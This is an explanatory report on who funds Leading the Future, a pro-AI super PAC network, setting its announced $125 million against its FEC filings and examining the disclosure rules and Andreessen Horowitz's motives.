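# Who funded Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC that reported raising $125 million in 2025

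## Leading the Future and the rules for disclosing its donors

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate with them. It registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects campaign finance reports, on August 15, 2025. It works with several affiliated committees and a nonprofit to elect politicians who favor light, nationwide rules for artificial intelligence. Its best-known backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In January 2026 its leaders said the network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but less than half of that sum appears in the FEC filings they made the same day. Understanding the donor list requires knowing how the groups in the network are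 connected and which gifts they must legally disclose.

Leading the Future launched publicly ten days after it registered, and outlets including SiliconANGLE covered the launch (*Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC*, 2025). In its press release, which the business site Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group reported more than $100 million in initial funding "already committed" and named as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. Because a commitment is a promise to give later, nobody outside the group could tell that day how much of the $100 million it had received.

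Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one, run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital campaign firm that has worked for more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York. He has also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, since 2023, according to Moore's *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025).

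### One national framework

Vlasto described the goal to CNBC, in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), as a "broad, national, consistent framework" for governing AI. Congress has not passed one, and states have written their own AI laws. Vlasto and Moffatt call these laws a patchwork and argue that they slow American companies in a race with China.

Congress can end a patchwork of state laws through federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. How much authority states would lose depends on the wording. A state may keep a stricter law if the national rule is a minimum, but it cannot enforce its own version if the national rule is the only one allowed. Congress could also bar states from regulating AI without adopting any national rules. The House came close to that in 2025, when it passed a ten-year moratorium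 on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the idea, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025). The Senate removed the moratorium after objections from both parties.

Attempts to override state AI laws continued in November 2025, when the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign urging Congress to do so. It gave the plan first to CNBC, whose story ran in Newsio as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025). In July 2026, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do." Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with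 nothing."

The dispute is mostly over what would replace the state laws. Brad Carson, who heads the rival group Public First Action and has fought preemption bills, told CNBC he could accept preemption as part of a "comprehensive federal approach." The Washington news outlet NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI legislation. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such, but the New York race only partly supports his denial.

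### A lead committee, two party committees and a nonprofit

Leading the Future raises most of the network's money and passes large amounts to two other super PACs, Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. It sent each of them $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Axios in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network also includes a state-level committee, American Mission Florida, for which Axios reported $3 million in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

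Election law doesn't require a separate committee for each party, since a single super PAC may support any candidate. The split lets the network support friendly candidates in both parties, according to the research project Citation Needed, and oppose those who want stronger oversight. It probably helps mainly with appearances, because a voter in a Democratic primary who sees an ad from a committee that works only in Democratic races may never learn that a sister committee is helping Republicans.

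The split adds a step to tracing donors. By mid-October 2026 Think Big had raised $25.03 million, and Transformer's *Think Big* page traces $24.5 million of it to Leading the Future. Anyone looking up who paid for a Think Big ad will therefore nearly always find another committee in the same network, and has to check that committee's donors to find the people behind the money.

Build American AI, unlike Leading the Future, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a tax-exempt advocacy group. It may do some political work, but elections may not be its primary activity (Congressional Research Service, 2018). It runs issue campaigns, such as the $10 million one on preemption, and does not have to disclose its donors.

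### The first two races: Alex Bores and Chris Gober

By the end of January 2026 the network had entered only two congressional races. In New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, it opposed Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman who had helped lead the push for the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk who was seeking the seat of the retiring Republican Michael McCaul.

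Leading the Future was evidently willing to accept a state AI law that resembled another state's and required less of developers than an earlier version. Before the RAISE Act became law, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed legislators to soften its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future then supported the final act, CNBC reported, while still spending about $8 million against Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the tougher version.

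Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but the $8 million alone does not explain his loss. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the combined spending by Leading the Future and Public First for or against him at $21.3 million, which leaves roughly $13 million on Bores's side. Gober won his Republican primary. Of the network's 28 favored candidates, only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost when CNBC tallied the results that July, after Texas had finished choosing its nominees.

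### How a donation becomes public

Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court, in *Citizens United v. FEC*, allowed corporations and unions to pay for election ads from their own treasuries. A federal appeals court then struck down limits on contributions to groups that only buy such ads independently of candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) describes the reasoning that if independent spending does not corrupt, the government has no anticorruption reason to limit the contributions that fund it. The courts left disclosure requirements in place.

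Super PACs such as Leading the Future may accept contributions of any size from individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. They may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations.

Once an individual's gifts pass $200 in a calendar year, the committee must itemize them, which means giving the donor a separate entry in its report. Under the federal rule, *Uniform reporting of receipts* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the entry has to include:

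- the donor's name and mailing address
- the donor's occupation and employer
- the date the committee received the money, and the amount

A company's entry has no occupation or employer, and a person's entry sometimes lacks them too. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) has "information requested per best efforts" in place of Anna Brockman's employer and occupation. The form has no space for a donor's motive, so any explanation of why someone gave has to come from interviews, public statements or guesswork.

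The treasurer signs each report, and a false report can lead to penalties. Press releases about fundraising aren't signed this way, so there is good reason to trust the filing when the two disagree about money received.

In a year without a federal election, a committee on the ordinary schedule reports twice, once for the months to June 30 and once for the months to December 31. The FEC's *2025 Semi-annual reports (PACs and parties)* page gives January 31 as the due date for the second, year-end report. Leading the Future registered in August, too late for the first report, and filed its own first report on January 30, 2026. A donor who gave in August could therefore go undisclosed for more than five months. Committees report more often in an election year. JD Supra's *Compliance Reminder* gives April 15 and July 15 as the first quarterly deadlines of 2026, and more reports follow in the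 autumn.

Super PACs disclose their spending much sooner than their donors. On February 14, 2026, Think Big filed a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) covering $124,722.22 of digital advertising against Bores from the previous two days, but voters had to wait until April to learn who had given money since January 1. The spending reports may also hide who receives the money. In May 2026, the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were "routing virtually all of their payments through shell companies." The complaint does not concern the disclosure of donors.

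These reports list contributions by the date they are received, so they leave out pledges that haven't been paid. The FEC's *Date Made / Date Received* (2012) explains that a campaign that receives a contribution on January 1 includes it in the first report covering the new year, even if the donor made it in December. The organizers could therefore truthfully announce $100 million in pledges in August and file a report with far less in January.

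Gifts to a 501(c)(4) stay out of FEC reports for another reason. The nonprofit is not a political committee, so it does not ordinarily report to the FEC. It files an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but since 2020 it has not routinely had to give the IRS its donors' names. According to Proskauer's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Nonprofit Donor Disclosure Requirements* (2020), the group still reports the amount from each donor of $5,000 or more and keeps the names in its own records in case the IRS asks for them.

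A nonprofit that spends more than $250 in a year on messages that expressly urge people to elect or defeat a federal candidate must report to the FEC and identify donors who gave more than $200 to influence elections. An appeals court upheld a broad reading of that duty in 2020, according to the FEC's *Appeals court affirms invalidation of disclosure rule in Crossroads GPS v. CREW* (2020). Broadcast ads that merely name a candidate shortly before an election can also trigger a report. Otherwise, a nonprofit can praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI and keep its donors private if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat."

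### Following $1 million through the records

Suppose an investor wires $1 million to Leading the Future on September 15, 2025. The treasurer records her name, address, occupation and employer, along with the date and amount. On January 30, 2026, anyone can read the entry online in the year-end report. If she only promises the money in September and wires it on January 2, her name first appears in the April report instead.

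Now suppose Leading the Future forwards the $1 million to Think Big for ads against Bores. Think Big lists Leading the Future as the contributor. A reader can go back to the lead committee's report and find the investor there among the other donors, but cannot match her dollars to a particular ad, because the committee pools what it receives. (Anyone who adds up the two committees' receipts will also count her million twice.)

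Suppose instead that she sends the same $1 million to Build American AI, which spends it on ads calling for a national AI law. The FEC receives no report of her donation. The nonprofit's annual return to the IRS includes the $1 million in its total for the year and also lists it separately, without her name. A viewer can find out that Build American AI paid for the ad, but not who gave it the money.

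If the nonprofit then gave the money to Leading the Future, the super PAC would have to itemize the gift, but under Build American AI's name, not the investor's. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that super PACs must report their donors, but these reports do not necessarily reveal the original source of the funds. The investor could announce the gift herself, as the AI developer Anthropic did when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which also does not publish its donors.

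## What the January 2026 filings show and why they fall short of $125 million

Leading the Future, Think Big and American Mission all filed their year-end reports with the FEC on Friday, January 30, 2026. Together the three super PACs had received $50.85 million from outside donors. NOTUS reported the same day that the group said its super PACs and affiliated nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash.

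The two accounts can both be true, because these reports don't cover pledges or gifts to the nonprofit. But the difference of about $74 million is more than the total the donors are known to have paid in 2025.

### The lead committee's report, line by line

Leading the Future reported $50,100,000 in contributions from four donors between August 15 and December 31, 2025. A16Z Capital Management, LLC, which belongs to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million on August 22, and Perplexity gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12. The committee reported no small donors, loans or money from other committees.

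When the group announced more than $100 million in commitments on August 25, it had received $25.1 million, about a quarter of that sum.

The report also lists $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, marked "partnership attribution." These entries assign the firm's $25 million to the two men and add nothing to the total. Adding up every contribution on the list therefore gives $75.1 million, which is $25 million too much.

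The committee's only other income was $210,579.36 in interest from Chain Bridge Bank. That brings total receipts to $50,310,579.36, which some news stories report as $50.3 million.

Leading the Future paid out $11,039,407.59 in the same period, and most of that stayed in the network:

- $10 million went to the affiliates on December 15, half to American Mission and half to Think Big.
- $500,000 went to Build American AI, the nonprofit, on October 9. The committee entered it under "other disbursements."
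- $539,407.59 went on running costs.

About $386,000 of the running costs went to Prusik Partners, a Nevada company that billed for management consulting, legal fees and website services. Schoen Survey Research received $89,000 for polling, and nearly all the rest went to a law firm and a compliance consultant. The lead committee bought no election ads itself. It finished the year with $39,271,171.77 and no debts.

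### Three donor lists

Think Big reported receiving $5.5 million, made up of the $5 million transfer and $500,000 from Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page dates his gift to October 21. American Mission reported receiving $5.25 million, including $250,000 from investor Joe Lonsdale's company, Lonsdale Enterprises. The rest came from the lead committee.

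News summaries often merge the three committees' donor lists. NOTUS, relying on the super PAC, named Conway and Lonsdale among the main donors to Leading the Future, although neither appears in the lead committee's report. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) describes a $50.8 million haul for one super PAC, but that figure matches only the three committees' combined total. The mistake barely changes the total, but it sends anyone checking Conway's gift to the wrong filing. It also hides that he gave to the committee for Democratic races, while Lonsdale's company gave to the one for Republican races.

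The table below keeps the committees apart and leaves out interest and transfers.

| Donor | Legal payer | Receiving committee | Date | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $25,000,000 | 49.2% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman, $12,500,000 each | Leading the Future | September 12, 2025 | $25,000,000 | 49.2% |
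| Ron Conway | Ronald Conway | Think Big | October 21, 2025 | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| Joe Lonsdale | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | By December 31, 2025 | $250,000 | 0.5% |
| Perplexity | "Perplex AI Inc." | Leading the Future | August 22, 2025 | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | | | | **$50,850,000** | **100%** |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

One firm and one married couple supplied 98.3% of the disclosed donor money. If either had not donated, the network would have reported less than $26 million.

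The total can be checked against the official figures. A table that the FEC (2026) generated in March lists the three committees' receipts for 2025 as $50,310,579, $5,500,000 and $5,250,000, or $61.06 million together. Subtracting the interest and the $10 million in transfers, which the affiliates report as income, leaves $50.85 million.

The same table lists closing balances of $5,381,648 for Think Big and $4,988,152 for American Mission. Adding the lead committee's cash brings the total to $49.64 million. Think Big had spent only $118,353 and American Mission $261,848, nearly all of it on ads in the first two races, Alex Bores's and Chris Gober's.

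The network's apparent size at the start of 2026 depended heavily on which total people used. With $125 million, Leading the Future and its affiliates would have been almost as big as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which took in $132.8 million in 2025, according to the FEC's table. Their $50.85 million total made them somewhat smaller than SMP, a super PAC for Senate Democrats, which took in $59.3 million. A group that wants candidates to think about its money before taking a position on AI has an obvious reason to prefer the higher number.

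### Did Build American AI get $500,000 or $5 million?

NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big, American Mission and Build American AI. The committee's own report lists $500,000 for Build American AI, a nonprofit, and its other figures confirm that amount. A $5 million gift would have raised the committee's spending to about $15.5 million and left it with about $34.8 million in cash, but it had $39.3 million, as NOTUS also reported.

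The nonprofit's $10 million campaign for a national AI law began in November 2025, a month after the lead committee gave it $500,000. The two affiliates can't have paid for the campaign, since their combined spending for the year was about $380,000. The lead committee gave the nonprofit nothing more in the first quarter of 2026, when its only payment outside the super PACs, apart from running costs, was the $3 million for American Mission Florida. So unless the campaign was far smaller than advertised, the nonprofit must have had several million dollars from donors who don't appear in the table.

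### What could make up the other $74 million

The filings disclose $50.85 million, which is $74.15 million less than the claimed $125 million. Neither double counting nor small donors can explain the gap. Counting the transfers twice and adding the interest would bring the total to only $61 million. The lead committee reported no small donors, and named donors account for practically everything the affiliates received.

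The remaining explanations are money outside the federal super PACs and money that had not yet arrived. Any outside money most likely went to Build American AI, since the group's $125 million expressly included its nonprofit side. A state committee could also have taken gifts directly, which would appear in state records instead of the FEC's. Money yet to arrive would be commitments, which the group counted at its launch and may well have counted again in January, though "raised" suggests money in hand.

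The group's cash figure makes it very unlikely that the nonprofit accounts for the whole gap. If the network had received $125 million by December 31 and had $70 million left, it would have spent $55 million. The three super PACs paid less than $1 million in total to recipients outside the network, so Build American AI would have had to spend the other $54 million or so in a few months, more than five times the announced budget of its one big campaign. It is much more likely that a large part of the $125 million had been pledged but not yet received.

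The super PACs' cash also falls short of the announced figure, at $49.64 million rather than $70 million, a gap of $20.36 million. Commitments are a poor explanation, because pledged money isn't cash until it is received. The lead committee received no contributions between January 1 and February 10, so a January donation made after the books closed but before the announcement doesn't explain the gap either.

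Build American AI is again the most likely holder of the missing $20 million, and it doesn't publish its bank balance in FEC reports. The leaders might also have counted money they expected within weeks as "cash on hand", which the FEC filings can't rule out.

### Which donors appeared in 2026

If part of the $125 million was in commitments, donors who kept them should appear in later reports. The only contribution that Leading the Future reported for the first quarter of 2026 was another $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, paid on February 11, twelve days after the year-end filings. It brought the network's disclosed donor money to $75.85 million, of which Andreessen Horowitz had given 65.9% and the Brockmans 33.0%.

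In April the group announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million to date, according to Axios. This is odd at first sight. If the $125 million had all been in hand at New Year, the firm's new $25 million should have lifted the total to at least $150 million. The simplest explanation is that the group had already counted at least $10 million of that payment in its 2025 figure, before receiving it. ("More than $140 million" could in principle mean $150 million, but fundraisers rarely round down that far.)

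If the group had already counted the full $25 million, the rise from $125 million to $140 million must have come from other money, which doesn't appear in the FEC reports. The April announcement therefore doesn't help reconcile the group's claims with its filings. The gap shrank from about $74 million to about $64 million, largely because a donor paid what he had probably already promised.

By then some readers were treating the announced $125 million as money already spent. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), from May, begins by stating that a handful of wealthy tech investors "have spent over $125 million" funding the network, although the donors had put $75.85 million into its super PACs at that point. The complaint's argument doesn't depend on the figure.

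No other large donor appeared in the spring. Leading the Future started the second quarter with $51.1 million, sent $20 million to its affiliates and ended with $31.5 million, according to Axios. A new gift of $10 million or more would have left a much larger balance, unless the committee spent it before the quarter ended.

A version of Citation Needed's page from after mid-October puts the lead committee's total at $75.1 million, which equals its 2025 contributions plus the February payment, and lists no later contributions. Transformer covers Think Big's receipts up to October 14 and names only Leading the Future and Conway as sources of that money.

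The cash left in October is also consistent with the $75.85 million figure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing the analysis by Sledge, puts that cash at $34 million across the network, which implies spending of roughly $42 million. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in independent expenditures, and the payments to the Florida committee and Build American AI add $3.5 million, for a total of $41.1 million. The dates don't line up perfectly, and these amounts leave out running costs and interest, but another $25 million donor would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

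### Trackers that count the same money twice

Several public trackers give higher totals for the network, and readers could mistake the difference for money from new donors. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million counts $5 million twice. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big, but $5 million of that was a transfer from Leading the Future and is already in Leading the Future's own $75.1 million. Only the remaining $500,000 came from outside the network. An earlier version of Citation Needed's page gave the correct total, $75.8 million.

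Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) reports each committee's total receipts, so its $75.54 million for Leading the Future up to March 31 includes about $436,000 in interest. Total receipts are a sensible measure for one committee, but adding them across committees counts transfers between them twice. Adding Think Big's receipts up to mid-October to Leading the Future's total gives more than $100 million, which would suggest that the network had received the amount it announced at its launch, but nearly all of Think Big's money had come from Leading the Future.

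The funding of Building the Future, a late addition to the network, is harder to trace. This super PAC for candidates who support data centers began running ads in mid-October 2026 and spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer shows that it had raised nothing by September 30, so it must have received money or credit after that date. The lead committee is the natural guess, since it paid for nearly everything Think Big did, and Citation Needed describes all the network's committees as drawing on the same core backers.

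Gifts that arrived after October 14 belong in the post-election reports, due December 3, so the totals above could miss a donor who first gave in the last weeks of the campaign. A large gift from such a donor is unlikely, since at the end of October Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the group as shrinking. Even if there was one, a new donor's gift in November 2026 could hardly support a claim about money raised in 2025.

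### One way the numbers could fit together

The second commitment did not turn into a payment. Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give another $25 million, as Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported on October 1. If the group had counted this sum and Andreessen Horowitz's second payment in its January claim, the $125 million comes apart quite neatly:

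- $50.85 million that the three super PACs received in 2025
- $25 million that Andreessen Horowitz paid in February 2026
- $25 million that the Brockmans did not pay
- $24.15 million left over, presumably for Build American AI

The first three items, $50 million each from the firm and the couple plus the three smaller gifts, total $100.85 million. That would also explain the "more than $100 million" figure from August 2025. The last item fits the cash gap too. If Build American AI raised $24.15 million, received another $500,000 from the lead committee and still held $20.36 million at New Year, it had spent about $4.3 million, which is believable for a nonprofit several weeks into a $10 million campaign.

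This is guesswork from round numbers, and other combinations would also fit. For example, the nonprofit may have raised and spent more, with fewer commitments making up the rest. The group could also have rounded the $125 million by a million or two. But the reconstruction explains both gaps without assuming that anyone lied or that a large donor escaped the FEC's notice. If it is right, the network eventually received about $100 million of the $125 million it said it had raised in 2025, and a quarter of that came after the year ended.

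It would also change how concentrated the funding looks. The firm and the couple gave 98.3% of what the super PACs disclosed for 2025. If other people gave the nonprofit its $24.15 million, the two big donors' share of all the money received falls to about two-thirds. If the firm and the couple gave that money too, their share is even higher than 98.3%. Build American AI's 2025 tax return would show how much it raised in total, which is enough to test the reconstruction even without the donors' names.

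## The $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's firm

Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, paid its first $25 million three days before Leading the Future launched publicly. The firm, also known as a16z, invests outside investors' money in technology companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. Reporters have credited the gift sometimes to the firm and sometimes to the two men, and the FEC filing partly supports both versions.

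### One payment under three names

Leading the Future's year-end report lists a $25 million payment from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, of Menlo Park, California, on August 22, 2025. A note beside the amount, "see attribution below," refers to two $12.5 million entries that split the payment between Andreessen and Horowitz.

A16Z Capital Management, which paid Leading the Future, is the firm's management company. It advises the firm's investment funds and collects fees from them. According to Congress.wiki, it was formerly called AH Capital Management and lobbies on cryptocurrency, banking and tax rules. The consultancy Raab Government Strategies names it as a client, at the same Sand Hill Road address, in a federal lobbying form.

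Some coverage names the founders as the donors instead of the firm. NOTUS reported that Andreessen and Horowitz "each personally gave" $12.5 million in 2025. Transformer lists each man, but not the firm, as a $25 million donor by the end of March 2026, after a second payment. Citation Needed also names the founders but credits the firm with the combined $50 million. These reports describe the same money, and the filings show no separate gifts from the founders' own accounts.

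### What "partnership attribution" means

Election law can treat a limited liability company (LLC) as either a partnership or a corporation, depending mainly on its tax status. According to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, an LLC counts as a partnership if it has chosen that status with the IRS or has made no choice, and as a corporation if it has chosen corporate status or has publicly traded shares.

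When a partnership gives, it must tell the committee in writing which partners are contributing and how much to assign to each. The committee reports the whole payment and then adds the partners' portions as memo entries. In an example from the FEC's *Partnership contributions*, Abigail Adams and Dolley Madison each own half of the "First Ladies Partnership." When the partnership gives $2,000, the committee discloses $1,000 from each woman. Leading the Future's entries follow the same pattern.

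Under the rule, a partnership's gift to a candidate counts against the partners' contribution limits as well as its own, which stops people from using a partnership to get around their personal limits. Super PACs have no contribution limits, so for them the rule mainly serves to reveal who is behind an LLC. The FEC took years to enforce the rule for super PACs. Commissioners split 3–3 in earlier cases, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Donors and Super PACs Beware*, before a majority applied the rule in a case involving two $100,000 gifts from LLCs.

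The equal split between the founders suggests that the two of them bore the cost. A partnership normally divides a gift according to each partner's share of the profits. If Andreessen and Horowitz each took 20% of the profits, the firm would attribute $5 million to each of them and $15 million to the other partners. The partners can agree on a different division, but the firm must then deduct the amount it reports for each named partner from that partner's profits.

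The $12.5 million entries have two likely explanations. The founders may be the management company's only partners, with equal shares. Or, since they are its principal owners, there may also be smaller partners, who agreed that the founders would cover the gift. Either way, if the firm followed the rule, the $25 million came out of the two men's profits.

The contribution still differs from an ordinary personal donation because the money came from a company account, and the group's launch announcement named the firm, not its founders, as the supporter. The Brockmans, by contrast, appear in the filing as individuals who did not give through a company. The attribution to Andreessen and Horowitz also doesn't show whether they were acting on their own political views or on the firm's business interests, or whether anyone else at the firm had a say. The contribution is probably best described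 as a company payment made at the founders' expense.

The $25 million came from the firm's management company, not from the separate funds that hold the firm's investments. Most of the money in those funds belongs to outside investors, who may have contributed indirectly because the fees they pay are part of the management company's income.

### How the firm makes money from AI

A venture capital firm buys stakes in young private companies and hopes to sell them years later for much more. It usually charges its funds an annual fee, often around 2% of the money in them, and keeps a share of the profits, often 20%. Andreessen Horowitz does both, though its rates may differ.

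Suppose a fund pays $100 million for 5% of an AI company worth $2 billion. If the company grows to $40 billion and the fund still owns 5%, its stake is worth $2 billion, a profit of $1.9 billion. If the firm takes 20% of that profit, it earns $380 million from one successful investment, more than seven times the $50 million it has given Leading the Future. A law that slightly changed the odds of such an outcome would matter more to the firm than the cost of the donation.

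Andreessen Horowitz depends on very large outcomes. *The Power Brokers*, a profile that the firm republished, reports that a rival calculated in 2015 that the firm would need a portfolio worth $240 billion to $480 billion to return five to ten times the money in its first four funds. Andreessen dismissed the math and answered that the firm was "going after big game." The profile also reports that the firm had just raised another $15 billion, which brought its assets under management to more than $90 billion. By the end of April 2026 the figure was above $100 billion, according to Altss' *Andreessen Horowitz*.

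The firm also invests in biotechnology, cryptocurrency, games and defense, so only part of that money is in AI. But its AI investments include several companies that train their own advanced models:

- OpenAI, in which it bought shares in 2023
- Mistral, the French developer, whose large funding round it led the same year
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, both in 2024
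- Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, whose $2 billion first round it led in 2025

The firm has also backed many companies that build products on top of AI models, such as the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Venture firms seldom publish the size of their stakes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the firm's expected profit depends on OpenAI. But both of Leading the Future's big donors, the firm and the Brockmans, have a financial interest in OpenAI. Sledge describes the group as bankrolled by OpenAI's president "and its investors."

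State laws could affect these companies differently. California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI earns well over that amount, but a new developer may earn far less. Laws on particular uses of AI can apply to much smaller businesses. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots has no revenue threshold and lets injured users sue. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, covered developers of any size if their systems helped make decisions about things like jobs and loans.

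### The firm's case for national rules

Andreessen Horowitz presents itself as a defender of "Little Tech," its name for start-ups. Its argument against a patchwork of state laws is mostly about fixed costs. A company has to find out which laws apply, pay lawyers to interpret them and change its product where they conflict, and much of this work costs about the same whether the company has ten employees or 100,000. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, a start-up with $5 million in revenue spends a tenth of it, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.001%. The firm concludes that large companies can handle 50 sets of rules and may benefit from them, because the cost keeps competitors out.

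The firm also wants the law to focus on how people use AI rather than how developers build it. It argues that fraud and discrimination are already illegal and that prosecutors should pursue them whether or not the offender used AI. When a state regulates how developers build a model, it affects everyone who uses that model, including people in states with different rules. In proposals published in December 2025, the firm asked Congress to set a national transparency standard for AI models and to protect children, while leaving states free to police harmful uses within their borders.

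Leading the Future makes a similar case in more general terms, with more emphasis on China and American jobs. When the group launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who favored leaving more to private industry.

Critics think the donors are mainly protecting their own interests. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future's purpose as electing candidates who favor the AI industry and "ousting those deemed unfavorable to their interests." In April 2026, advocacy organizations wrote to a group of Democrats, urging them to reject the super PAC's support. Their letter, quoted by Axios, cited job losses, deepfakes and "the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies." That last complaint contradicts the idea that the firm is working for small companies.

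### Does the small-company argument hold up?

The argument about fixed costs is sound and applies well to laws like Colorado's. A ten-person company selling hiring software in several states could struggle to keep up with each state's definitions and paperwork. A single national law would help it, even if the law were fairly strict.

The concern about small companies applies much less well to the laws on advanced models, which legislators wrote with size thresholds. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. No ordinary start-up would have had to follow it. The network spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act who had pushed for that version. This was 22% of its spending for or against candidates, and more than it spent on anyone else. Making him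 its largest target would be strange if its main worry were small companies.

In 2024, when the firm fought SB 1047, a California bill with a similar threshold, it argued that such a law could hurt start-ups even if it didn't cover them. Start-ups often build on models from larger developers, especially models that anyone can download and modify. If a developer could be liable for what others do with its model, it might stop releasing it. This is a serious objection to broad liability, but a weaker one to requiring developers to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which is most of what remained in the final RAISE Act that Leading the Future accepted.

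A developer that raises $2 billion in its first funding round can reach the RAISE Act's threshold of $100 million in computing spending before it has many employees or customers. Thinking Machines Lab is "little" by headcount but might not be under the Act. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm needs some of its start-ups to become enormous, so a rule that applies only to large developers would still cover the companies it most hopes to own.

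The critics' account therefore fits the firm's behavior better than the small-company argument does, at least in New York. But protecting OpenAI doesn't fully explain that behavior. An investor who cared only about OpenAI might welcome expensive rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford, while light rules for everyone suit Andreessen Horowitz better because it has also invested in several of those rivals.

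The firm's record on national rules is mixed. The moratorium it supported in 2025 would have ended the patchwork of state laws without putting national rules in their place. The December proposals were more substantial, but they came after the moratorium had failed, and they would still remove much of the states' power over how developers build models. The firm appears to want uniform, light rules, and to have been willing to accept uniformity even when it meant little regulation.

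Andreessen and Horowitz may sincerely believe in the super PAC's goals. Andreessen wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing down AI would lead to deaths, two years before Leading the Future existed. He also invests in what he believes in, so his convictions and financial interests nearly always align, and an FEC report can't show which of them motivated the contributions.

### The crypto model

Andreessen and Horowitz had already funded a similar campaign through Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which began in March 2023 and raised about $260 million by the end of 2024. Fairshake had one affiliate for Democratic races and one for Republican races. According to Sledge, its method was to build up a huge reserve, use it to punish candidates who wanted stricter regulation, and support allies in both parties.

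Fairshake's main donors were:

| Donor | Who paid | 2023–24 | Toward the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | Company | $93.5 million | $52.5 million |
| Andreessen and Horowitz | Recorded under the two founders, probably as attributions of their firm's payments | $67 million | $23.8 million |
| Ripple, a cryptocurrency payments company | Company | $45 million | $48 million |
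| Jump Trading, a trading firm | Company | $25 million | — |
| Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, founders of an exchange | Individuals | $4.9 million | — |

With their $50 million for Leading the Future, the founders and their firm have put about $141 million into the two networks.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake's two-party structure and shares a strategist, Josh Vlasto, with it. According to Moore, it also planned to publish scorecards rating candidates, as a group founded by Coinbase had done for cryptocurrency. By June 2024 Fairshake had backed the winner in 33 of the 35 congressional primaries it entered, and that autumn it spent about $40 million helping to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes the AI donors as drawing on that success.

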